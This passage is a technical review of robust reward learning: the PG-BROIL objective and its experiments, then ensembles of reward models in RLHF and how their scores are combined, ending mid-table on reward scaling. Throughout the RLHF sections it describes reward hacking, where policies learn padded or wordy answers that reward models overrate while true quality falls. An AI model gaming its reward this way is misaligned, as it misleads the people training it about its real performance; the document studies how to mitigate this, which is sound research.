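In any problem with finitely many states and actions, an ordinary fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomizes. So if every solution to the soft-robust objective randomizes, no fixed reward, including any weighted average of the candidates, can have only those solutions as its optimal policies.

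Whether a random policy is worth having depends on how often it acts. The factory can replace parts in only some of its machines, so a random policy spreads the risk across them. Someone who receives a single answer from the two-answer policy gets no such protection, because that answer is either A or B and is worth nothing under one of the candidate reward functions.

Training is less steady when the weights change between updates. If each worst-case update moves $p$ by 0.03 in the direction of the gradient, $p$ falls from 0.90 to 0.51 after 13 updates, drops to 0.48 on the next, and then alternates between those two values. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation. With entropic risk and $\lambda = 0$, the gradient with respect to $p$ is proportional to $-\tanh(\beta(p - 1/2))$, which shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the equal mixture.

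The weights also depend on noisy estimates. If the true $p$ is 0.52 and the batch has 100 rollouts, A comes up fewer than 50 times in about three batches out of ten. The program then misidentifies the worst candidate and updates the policy in the wrong direction. Larger batches make this rarer, and near the optimum the mistake does little harm because the two returns are almost equal.

Breaking a tie the wrong way does more harm. If $\alpha$ is exactly 0.5, the tail holds one of the two candidates, and their returns are equally good thresholds. When the search picks the higher return, the printed formula puts both candidates in the tail with equal weight. Their gradients cancel, and the policy stops learning at whatever mixture it has reached. With the fractional correction at the threshold, the higher candidate gets no tail weight, and the gradient again pushes the policy toward the equal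 mixture.

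## PG-BROIL: what the experiments found

Javed and colleagues ran two groups of experiments. In the first, they set the probabilities of the candidate rewards by hand and tested whether lowering $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious. In the second, they inferred the candidates from a handful of preferences between demonstrations and compared PG-BROIL with five other methods of learning from demonstrations.

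### Tasks with a known prior

In CartPole, a standard exercise, a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. In this version, the reward at each step is $b$ times the cart's position, which is negative to the left of the centre. $b$ is equally likely to be −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 or 0.2. Its average is −0.4, so a cart one unit left of the centre earns +0.4 per step on average, but −0.2 in the worst case. One unit to the right, it earns −0.4 on average and −1 in the worst case. At the centre, it earns nothing whatever $b$ is. A policy trained on the average reward should therefore go left, and a cautious policy should stay at the centre. As $\lambda$ fell, the trained policies' CVaR rose and their expected return fell, as intended.

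No fixed weighting of the seven candidates would single out the cautious policy. Any weighted average of them is again a number times the position, so it favors one end of the track or, if the number is zero, makes all positions equally good. PG-BROIL can hold the cart near the middle because the worst candidate changes when the cart changes sides. (Strictly, the objective only requires the position to average zero. A cart that rolls evenly back and forth scores the same as one that stays put.)

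The flaw in the printed weight for the candidate at the threshold matters more here than in the gray-region task. Each candidate has probability 1/7, but at the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.95$ the tail holds only 5 percent of the probability, so the printed formula gives the worst candidate a tail share of about 2.9 instead of 1. The cart should leave the centre once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3 under the exact objective, but only once it exceeds about 0.59 with the printed weights.

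The pointmass navigation task is the gray-region problem with its five possible bonuses. In the full version, the robot moves against drag and random disturbances, and at every step it loses reward according to its distance from the goal. With high values of $\lambda$ it drove straight through the region, at 0.45 it partly avoided it, and with low values it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided it. The simplified calculation in the previous section didn't allow partial avoidance, and the robot crossed only when $\lambda$ was above 0.986. In the full task, a path can cut through more or less of the region, and the distance penalty presumably makes a detour lose much more reward than the 2 assumed there.

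Training on CVaR alone ($\lambda = 0$) went badly. The policy for $\lambda = 0.2$ did better on expected return, CVaR, or both, and worse on neither. Javed and colleagues suspect that the indicator function in the gradient is the cause, and the printed formula shows one way it could be. If the robot stays out of the gray region for a whole batch, its return is the same under all five candidates, so all five count as tail candidates and their weights add up to 25. If a single rollout enters the region, only the −500 candidate remains in the tail, with a weight of 1.25. The scale of the update can therefore change twentyfold between batches, although the Adam optimizer used in the paper would dampen the effect.

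The smooth entropic version can't have this problem, but Javed and colleagues report broadly similar results with it. At $\lambda = 0$ and 0.2, however, the robot clipped the edge of the gray region instead of avoiding it completely.

In the third task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a goal on a table. In one region of the table, the tip earns a bonus of +2 with 80 percent probability, 0 with 10 percent and −2 with 10 percent. The arm entered this region in a smaller share of episodes as $\lambda$ decreased.

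In Reacher, as in the gray-region task, the same candidate is always the worst, so a fixed reward could produce the same policies. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the setting in the paper, the exact objective is equivalent to a bonus of $3.4\lambda - 2$ in the region, which is negative when $\lambda$ is below about 0.59. Of the three tasks, only CartPole needs weights that change during training.

### TrashBot: three preferences and three features

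In the second group of experiments, the algorithm receives pairs of demonstrations, labeled to show which is better, instead of a prior over rewards. It infers a posterior over rewards from these pairs using Bayesian REX, a method that Daniel Brown and others published in 2020. Bayesian REX normally trains a policy next, using the average reward under that posterior. It is the most informative comparison because PG-BROIL infers the rewards in the same way and differs only in what it optimizes.

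TrashBot is a simulated robot that should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. Whenever it picks up a piece, a new one appears at a random place in the white area. One researcher steered the robot by hand to produce the demonstrations. Three preference pairs were meant to teach it that picking up trash is good, that being in the gray area is bad, and that picking up more trash while spending less time in the gray area is better. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: being in the gray area, being in the white area, and picking up trash.

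The other methods in the comparison were:

- Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which rewards the policy for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the demonstrations.
- RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning), which adds a CVaR over rollouts to GAIL.
- Preference-based RL, which trains on the single reward function that best fits the preferences.

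The results are averages over ten random seeds, with 100 test episodes of 100 steps for each seed:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray area |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL ($\lambda = 0.8$) | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| Preference-based RL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |

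Javed and colleagues attribute the average reward's failure to its weights. The robot was in the white area in most of the preferred behaviour, so the preferences left it unclear whether being there was itself a goal. The average reward penalized the gray area but gave about equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up trash. The robot could earn the white-area reward at every step just by staying there, so it had little incentive to collect trash. It wandered around the white area and sometimes slid over the edge when moving too fast.

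Some candidates in the posterior, however, gave the white area a negative weight. A robot that only stays there does badly under those candidates, so they enter the tail and push the policy to do something else. They also tended to give trash a higher weight. Across one seed's candidates, the correlation between the two weights was −0.46.

This account explains why PG-BROIL learned faster, but it doesn't show that the average reward has the wrong optimum. The trash lies in the white area, so a robot can collect it without losing any white-area reward. With equal weights of 1, a robot that idles in the white area for 100 steps earns 100, and one that also picks up eight pieces earns 108. The best policy under the average reward therefore collects as much trash as it can, as PG-BROIL's policy does. But collecting trash adds little to what the robot earns by idling, so training can easily end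 with a policy that idles.

PG-BROIL changes this proportion. In an invented example, the average reward weights both features at 0.35, while the worst candidate weights the white area at −0.2 and trash at 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the combined weights are 0.24 for the white area and 0.40 for trash, so a piece of trash now counts for more than a step of idling. Longer training or a lower white-area weight might have helped Bayesian REX too, but the paper reports longer runs only for GAIL.

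### How far the TrashBot numbers can be trusted

The standard deviations in the table seem to measure different things. An episode contains a whole number of gray steps, and whole numbers that average 0.1 have a standard deviation of at least 0.2, even allowing for rounding. The ± 0.1 for PG-BROIL must therefore be the spread between averages, probably one per seed. The much wider spreads for the other methods look like variation between single episodes.

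The paper's appendix also gives different results for PG-BROIL with the same amount of training (200,000 environment steps). Over 100 test episodes, it averaged 9.2 ± 2.2 pieces of trash and 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in the gray area. PG-BROIL still collected the most trash, since no other method averaged more than 3.4 pieces, but it no longer spent the fewest steps in the gray area, since Bayesian REX and preference-based RL each averaged 1.2. The appendix also reports that GAIL, with 82 times as much training, collected 3.3 pieces and spent 0.35 steps in the gray area.

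The comparison with RAIL is harder to interpret than the one with Bayesian REX. Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor result to its guarding against bad luck rather than reward uncertainty. That difference is real, but RAIL also had less to work with. It received only the better demonstration of each pair, and its classifier had to learn what matters, whereas PG-BROIL received a ready-made trash feature. GAIL, which had the same disadvantages and uses no risk measure, also did poorly.

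The researchers tried several values of $\lambda$ and chose 0.8 as the best based on trash collected and gray steps, the same quantities as in the table. They don't mention using separate runs to choose it. Someone who doesn't know the true reward couldn't tune $\lambda$ this way, and the values in the three preference-based experiments range from 0.15 to 0.8, so there is no obvious default.

### Reacher with new goal positions, and Atari Boxing

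The preference-based version of Reacher gives the clearest case for hedging. Javed and colleagues saved copies of an agent during its training, picked six demonstrations of different quality and ranked them by the true reward, which gave five preference pairs. In every demonstration, the uncertain region was far from both the arm and the goal. They then moved the goal to random positions for training and testing, so the region sometimes lay in the way.

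The candidate rewards had two features, being at the target and being in the uncertain region. Every candidate gave the target a strongly positive weight. Their weights for the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1, because no demonstration had entered it. The results are averages over three seeds, with 100 test episodes of 200 steps:

| Method | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|
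| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Preference-based RL | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL ($\lambda = 0.15$) | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

GAIL and RAIL stayed out of the region but hardly reached the target. Bayesian REX reached the target about as well as PG-BROIL, given the large spreads, but spent eight times as many steps in the region. Its average reward gave the region a positive weight, probably by chance, since the demonstrations contained no information about the region. With a different sample, the average might have been negative, and Bayesian REX would have avoided the region too. PG-BROIL is much less sensitive to this chance, because its tail contains candidates with a negative weight as long as the sample includes some.

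However, the table measures caution, not performance under a true reward. In the known-prior version of Reacher, the region had an 80 percent chance of being good. If the same were true here, avoiding it would usually be a mistake.

In the Atari game Boxing, the score is the number of hits landed minus the number of hits taken. The researchers trained an agent briefly, recorded four mediocre games and ranked them by score, which gave three preference pairs. The features recorded whether the agent hit its opponent, got hit, or kept its distance. Both the average reward and the best-fitting one gave a high weight to landing hits and did not account for the danger of staying close. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 with the best $\lambda$ tried, 0.3, while the five other methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. These results also come from three seeds.

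In all three experiments, the designer supplied two or three features that included the ones that mattered, and the posterior covered only their weights. In Boxing, the first two features determine the score exactly, so the true reward was among the possible candidates. None of the experiments tested what happens when every candidate reward misses something important. Javed and colleagues leave learning from raw images to future work.

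### A tail of one sample

According to the appendix, Bayesian REX ran its sampler for 20,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and thinned the rest to 20 reward functions. The paper never states outright that PG-BROIL used the same 20, but its analysis of PG-BROIL's posterior refers to "the 20 reward functions generated on seed 0". If they have equal weight, as MCMC samples normally do, each has a probability of 5 percent. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the value used for TrashBot, the CVaR is then the return under the worst sample.

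The TrashBot objective is therefore 0.8 times the average plus 0.2 times the minimum. With exact weights, the worst candidate counts for 0.24 and each of the others for 0.04. In Reacher and Boxing, where $\alpha$ was 0.9, the tail would contain the worst two of 20 candidates. The experiments support adding some worst-case training to the average, but they can't show that CVaR works better than a plain minimum.

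A tail this small also gives a noisy estimate, because 20 draws can easily miss the worst part of the posterior. A larger tail might not have helped, though, because Javed and colleagues found that $\lambda$ had little or no effect on behaviour at $\alpha \le 0.8$, where the tail holds at least four of the 20 equally weighted samples.

More samples would be the better remedy, and scoring rollouts against them takes little compute when the rewards are linear. A program can count the features in a rollout once, then multiply the counts by each candidate's weights to get the return under that candidate. The CVaR algorithm in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* draws new samples from the posterior at every update, so training doesn't depend on one fixed set. That algorithm deals with uncertain dynamics, but drawing new samples at every update would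 also work for rewards.

### Later work

No independent replication of the PG-BROIL experiments seems to have appeared. Later papers have built on the objective more than the algorithm. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) compares its own model with BROIL's original linear program. Its model uses value at risk instead of CVaR and also guards against errors in the reward distribution, which BROIL assumes is correct.

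*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a reward posterior from demonstrations, then trains one policy on the average reward and another on the CVaR of the worst 10 percent. Its tests include simple grid worlds, a lunar-landing game and simulated highway driving, and it compares the results with those of another inference method, ValueWalk. The new method's policies did only slightly worse than ValueWalk's overall, but its CVaR policy lagged behind in the tail, which suggests that the method captured the posterior's average better than its extremes. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored poorly under the posterior, especially on CVaR, so a low CVaR is weak evidence that a policy is bad under the true reward.

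## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

PG-BROIL averages each candidate's scores over many rollouts before comparing the candidates. Language-model training usually instead combines the candidates' scores for each individual answer and trains on the combined score. This is easy to add to existing training code because the algorithm still receives one score per answer, but it changes what the policy learns.

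In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the candidate reward functions are reward models. People compare pairs of answers, and a language model with a single numerical output is trained to score the preferred answer higher. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. To keep the policy $\pi_\theta$ near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most systems subtract a KL penalty, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, from the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With enough training, the policy still tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

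### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

An ensemble of $k$ reward models gives every answer $k$ scores, $r_1(x,y), \dots, r_k(x,y)$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning them into one:

- The mean, $\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$.
- The minimum, $\min_i r_i$, which they call worst-case optimization (WCO).
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma^2$, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). (The paper writes $\lambda$ for $c$, but $\lambda$ already has another meaning in PG-BROIL.)

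The table applies the rules to three invented answers with five scores each. The last column anticipates a formula that comes up below.

| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Effective reward, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 | 1.22 |
| C: 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

Answer B exploits a fault in one reward model. The mean ranks B above A, while the other two rules rank A first. A policy trained on the mean therefore learns to exploit the fault. This is expected, because the mean is itself a single reward function with its own faults.

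Both methods have drawbacks. The minimum gives B and C the same score, although four of the five models rate C highly. The variance penalty puts B below the lowest score that any model gave it. It also subtracts the same 2.88 from B and C, because variance doesn't distinguish a high outlier from a low one.

### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment, a setup that Gao and others had introduced. The 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers. The researchers then fitted five much smaller reward models to the same labels, each with a different random seed, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. The gold model scored the results. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

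The first experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With $n$ up to 12,500, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

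With PPO, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse.

This setup favors ensembles in one respect, because the labels were flipped at random and so pushed the reward models in no consistent direction. Human annotators can share a bias, such as preferring longer answers, and then every reward model fitted to their choices learns the same error. The setup cannot contain this kind of error because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth.

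Later in 2023, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), that study found that an ensemble protects better if its members already differ before reward-model fine-tuning than if they differ only in the fine-tuning. Even then, all the members shared some faults, which the policy could exploit. The five models that Coste and colleagues used shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning.

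### One formula for the three rules

For several years, researchers chose among these rules by trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one expression. The paper reports no experiments.

They replace the single score of an answer with a probability distribution $p$ over its possible rewards. For an ensemble, $p$ puts probability $1/k$ on each member's score. An imaginary adversary may swap $p$ for a less favorable distribution $Q$, but pays for the change:

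$$\tilde r(x,y) = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $p$ and is zero only if they are equal. To solve the problem, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives, for every $Q$,

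$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \;=\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log C$$

The adversary controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest, at zero, when $Q = Q^*$. What remains is the effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is the entropic risk measure from PG-BROIL's smooth variant, applied to the scores of one answer instead of a policy's expected returns. Increasing $\beta$ makes the measure less risk-averse, which is the opposite of what increasing PG-BROIL's parameter does.

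The three rules follow from it:

- **Mean.** As $\beta$ grows, any departure from $p$ becomes too expensive for the adversary, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean.
- **Minimum.** As $\beta$ shrinks, departures become free and $Q^*$ concentrates on the lowest score. For $k$ members, $\tilde r$ is never below the minimum and never more than $\beta \log k$ above it, so the two meet at $\beta = 0$.
- **Variance penalty.** Expanding the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$ gives $\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$, where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, a measure of asymmetry. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with $c = 1/(2\beta)$.

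If the reward of an answer has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance penalty is exact. The expectation of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is then an integral whose exponent is $-\frac{r}{\beta} - \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$, and completing the square turns this into

$$-\frac{\big(r - (\mu - \sigma^2/\beta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{\mu}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

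The first part is another Gaussian curve with the same width, so it integrates to 1 once the normalizing constant is included. The rest doesn't depend on $r$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\beta$ leaves

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The adversary moves the average reward down by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the price of doing so is half that amount.

The scores for answers B and C in the table are far from Gaussian. B's outlier is a high score, and the four low scores already determine the cautious estimate, so the exact formula gives B 1.22 rather than the −0.68 from the variance penalty. C's outlier is a low score, so the exact formula gives C slightly less than the variance penalty would.

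Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that $c = 1/(2\beta)$ needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play distinct roles and that they tie them for simplicity. A KL coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used, implies $c = 50$, whereas the value that worked best in the best-of-$n$ experiments was 0.5. With five members, the exact formula at $\beta = 0.01$ is at most 0.016 above the minimum, so it amounts to worst-case optimization. The variance version, which Hahami and colleagues recommend as the default for small ensembles, would often be far below the minimum, a defect at small $\beta$ that they point out themselves. They also calculate that estimating the variance from five members gives a relative error of about 71 percent, which a coefficient of 50 would magnify.

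The same paper shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. A common Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer with reward $r$ is "optimal" and averages over the possible rewards, which makes the effective reward $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. In the Gaussian case this equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises the score. The minus sign comes from the decision to guard against an adversary.

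### Combining per answer or per policy

All of these rules work on one answer at a time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) accordingly describes the variance penalty as "sample-wise". PG-BROIL instead measures the spread of the policy's expected returns. For the minimum, the two objectives are

$$\text{response level: } \;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{policy level: } \;\min_i\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

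where the averages run over prompts as well as answers. In the two-answer example from the background section, the response-level value is 0 for every policy, so there is nothing to learn, while the policy-level value reaches 0.5 for an even mix.

The response-level value cannot exceed the policy-level value. For any answer, the lowest score is at most $r_j(x,y)$ for every candidate $j$. Averaging over the policy's answers gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_i r_i] \le \mathbb{E}[r_j]$ for every $j$, including the candidate with the lowest expected return. The two values are equal if a single candidate gives the lowest score to every answer the policy produces, as the −500 candidate does in the gray-region task.

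The same argument applies to CVaR, the effective reward and the variance penalty, because each is a concave function of the list of candidate scores. Averaging the lists across responses and then applying the rule gives a value at least as high as applying the rule to each response and then averaging. Response-level combination is therefore always at least as pessimistic.

Taking the minimum reward for each response is more pessimistic than taking the minimum of the policy's average rewards, and sometimes the task needs that extra pessimism. Suppose that half of the prompts are about cooking and half about law, and that honest answers earn 1 under both of two reward models. Padded answers deserve 0 and receive it, except that the first model gives them 4 on cooking prompts and the second gives them 4 on legal prompts. A policy that pads every answer averages 2 under each model, so its policy-level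 minimum is 2, compared with 1 for the honest policy. Training on this objective therefore teaches the policy to pad. The response-level minimum is 0 for every padded answer and 1 for every honest one, so it favors the honest policy.

Whether to combine rewards at the policy level or the response level depends on what the candidates represent. If exactly one candidate is right about everything, the policy-level calculation is correct, and the padding policy in the last example would receive a reward of 2. Response-level combination allows a different candidate to be right about each answer. This is too pessimistic for rival hypotheses about one reward function, but it suits imperfect reward models that make mistakes in different places. It also suits cases where one bad answer does serious harm that good answers elsewhere cannot offset.

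Policy-level combination is appropriate when the candidates represent people who want different things. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group of people with similar preferences, then trains the policy to raise the expected return of the group that currently does worst. Apart from the KL penalty, this is PG-BROIL's objective with $\lambda = 0$ and a tail so small that it contains only the worst candidate. As in PG-BROIL, the group that determines the update can change as the policy improves. The two-answer policy would settle on the even mix, which gives each group the answer it prefers half of the time. The response-level minimum would count every answer as a failure because one group or the other dislikes it.

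Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, derive a theoretical policy-level variance penalty. They model the estimated reward of each answer as the true reward plus Gaussian noise, and subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma\, d}$ from the objective, where $d$ is the new policy's answer probabilities minus the starting policy's, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. The square root is the standard deviation of the estimated gain in return. Because they assume independent noise for each answer, the policy can reduce this penalty by spreading its probability over many uncertain answers, which would not reduce a response-level penalty. The independence assumption is questionable for reward models, since a model that overrates one padded answer will probably overrate others.

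### Results from 2025 and 2026

Banerjee and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm than this objective. It leaves each score unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty by the score's variance, so the policy is penalized more for moving toward answers on which the reward models disagree. They trained 80 policies with this algorithm and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source.

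In one setup, ten reward models built on Gemma-2B scored the answers of GPT-2, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. Training became more reliable from run to run, as the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29 percent to 5 percent. The average true reward was statistically the same, at 0.34 compared with 0.31 for ordinary PPO.

The other six combinations provide weaker evidence about reward hacking. In these, a commercial language model gave each answer a range of scores. The training reward was drawn at random from this range and the true reward was its midpoint, so the errors averaged out by construction. The penalties were also hard to compare, because a range 20 points wide has a variance of about 33, which replaces the coefficient of 1 in the ordinary runs. The policies may have varied less because a much stronger penalty kept them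 near the starting point, and only a comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty could rule this out.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, report a worse result for ensembles. They used a gold model based on Llama 3 8B, an Alpaca-7B policy, and reward models in three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their baselines included ensembles of four reward models, combined by the minimum or the variance penalty. Most of the baselines overoptimized, and the researchers attribute the ensembles' failure to unfamiliar answers, which all the members may overrate together. This conflicts with the 2023 results less than it seems to, because in those experiments the two rules eliminated overoptimization under PPO only with an added KL penalty.

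Dai and colleagues also measured the accuracy of reward models on unfamiliar answers. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a word fragment that would not have occurred at that point in the reward model's training data. When supported answers were compared with the starting policy's answers, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9 percent of the time. For unsupported answers, agreement fell to 58.1 percent, not far above chance, and these answers became more common as training went on. The results show that individual reward models become unreliable on such answers, but not that the members of an ensemble err in the same direction.

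Other researchers look for a measure of uncertainty that doesn't need an ensemble, partly because ensembles take more compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model to predict a range for each score. The model is used with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the paper's example, a wordy answer gets an unreliable score of 20 in a group that averages 9, which gives it an advantage of +1.66, while a good answer with a score of 8 gets −0.15. The method shrinks an answer's advantage toward zero when its range is wide, so the wordy answer has little effect on the policy, whereas a variance penalty would push the policy away from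 it.

The paper's model explained 54 percent of the variance in the HelpSteer dataset's helpfulness ratings, compared with 40 percent for an ensemble, on the half of the test answers that each method was most confident about. On UltraFeedback, another dataset, the figures were 79 and 63 percent. The abstract also claims a reduction in reward hacking, but the reported results measure only how well the model predicts ratings in fixed datasets.

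### Errors that all members share

The main objection to ensembles is that their members make the same mistakes. They usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. If every member overrates an answer by $s(x,y)$, then the mean, the minimum, the penalized mean and the effective reward all rise by $s(x,y)$, just as they would if the answer were better by that amount. PG-BROIL's objective has the same weakness, since a shared error raises the expected return under every candidate equally.

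Afrin and Shihab work out what this means for the size of an ensemble. Let each member's error have variance $\sigma^2$ and let any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean of $J$ members then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five members reduce the variance to $0.6\,\sigma^2$, and no number of members can reduce it below $0.5\,\sigma^2$. Five such members therefore reduce the variance as much as about 1.7 independent ones would, and adding more can never match more than two independent ones.

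Optimization magnifies the ensemble's remaining error. For best-of-$K$ selection, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2 v \log K}$ on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error, or a somewhat larger number if the errors are not Gaussian. At $K = 12{,}500$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bound is 4.3 for a single reward model. With $\rho = 0.5$, it falls to 3.4 for five members and 3.1 for an unlimited number. The proof extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved throughout. Policy training probably violates this condition, since the reward models in Dai and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy on unfamiliar answers.

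Disagreement among the members does not reveal an error they all share, because that error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Afrin and Shihab prove the stronger result that no calculation using only the members' scores can detect a shared error, however many members there are. They take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the answers to each prompt, add it to the true quality of each answer, and subtract it from every member's error. This changes the true quality but leaves every score the same.

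*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models assigned to answering "Yes" when evaluating a solution. The four came from different developers, though one was the model being trained. The average reward was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise. Using models from several developers did not prevent this, but because the experiment used the mean, it doesn't show that the minimum would have failed too.

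*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging with a proof that if a reward model is close to the true reward, the gains from training on it largely carry over to the true reward. The paper applies this to an ensemble average and derives how fast the result improves as members are added. This explains why ensembles often help, but the objection remains, because an average approaches the true reward only to the extent that the members' errors cancel. The proof also measures closeness on the starting policy's answers, so an error on an answer that was rare at the start counts for little, even if training later makes that answer common.

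A more practical response is to keep the policy to answers that the reward models score reliably. Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next word fragment in its training data. During policy training, their method assigns the lowest possible value to any fragment that this prediction rules out and leaves the other values unchanged. In their experiments, the gold score rose together with the reward model's score at all three sizes. The method cannot correct errors that the reward model makes on familiar answers, such as a preference for length learned from the annotators.

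Detecting those errors takes outside information about quality, such as a program that checks answers or a judge that is not in the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that a noisy outside judge adds the same noise to every member's measured error, which looks just like a shared error. To avoid this, they use two outside measures with independent errors. The covariance between the members' errors against the first measure and their errors against the second then contains only the ensemble's own errors. They consider this most credible when the two measures work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models might share errors.

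## Putting candidate rewards on a common scale: baseline regret, GDPO and related methods

CVaR, the minimum and the average all compare or add scores from different candidates, so they make sense only if a reward of 5 means the same thing under each. Human feedback rarely determines a common scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to every episode's total, leaves its best policy unchanged (as do certain step-by-step bonuses known as potential-based shaping). In the usual model of human preferences, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so no number of comparisons can determine the added constant.

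Both changes can alter what a policy learns from several candidates. In the two-answer example, candidate 1 gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, candidate 2 does the reverse, and the two candidates are equally probable. In the table, candidate 2's rewards change, but its reward for B stays higher than its reward for A.

| Candidate 2's rewards for A and B | Best policy on average | Best policy in the worst case |
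|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | any | A half of the time |
| 10 and 11 | any | always A |
| 0 and 10 | always B | A about 91 percent of the time |

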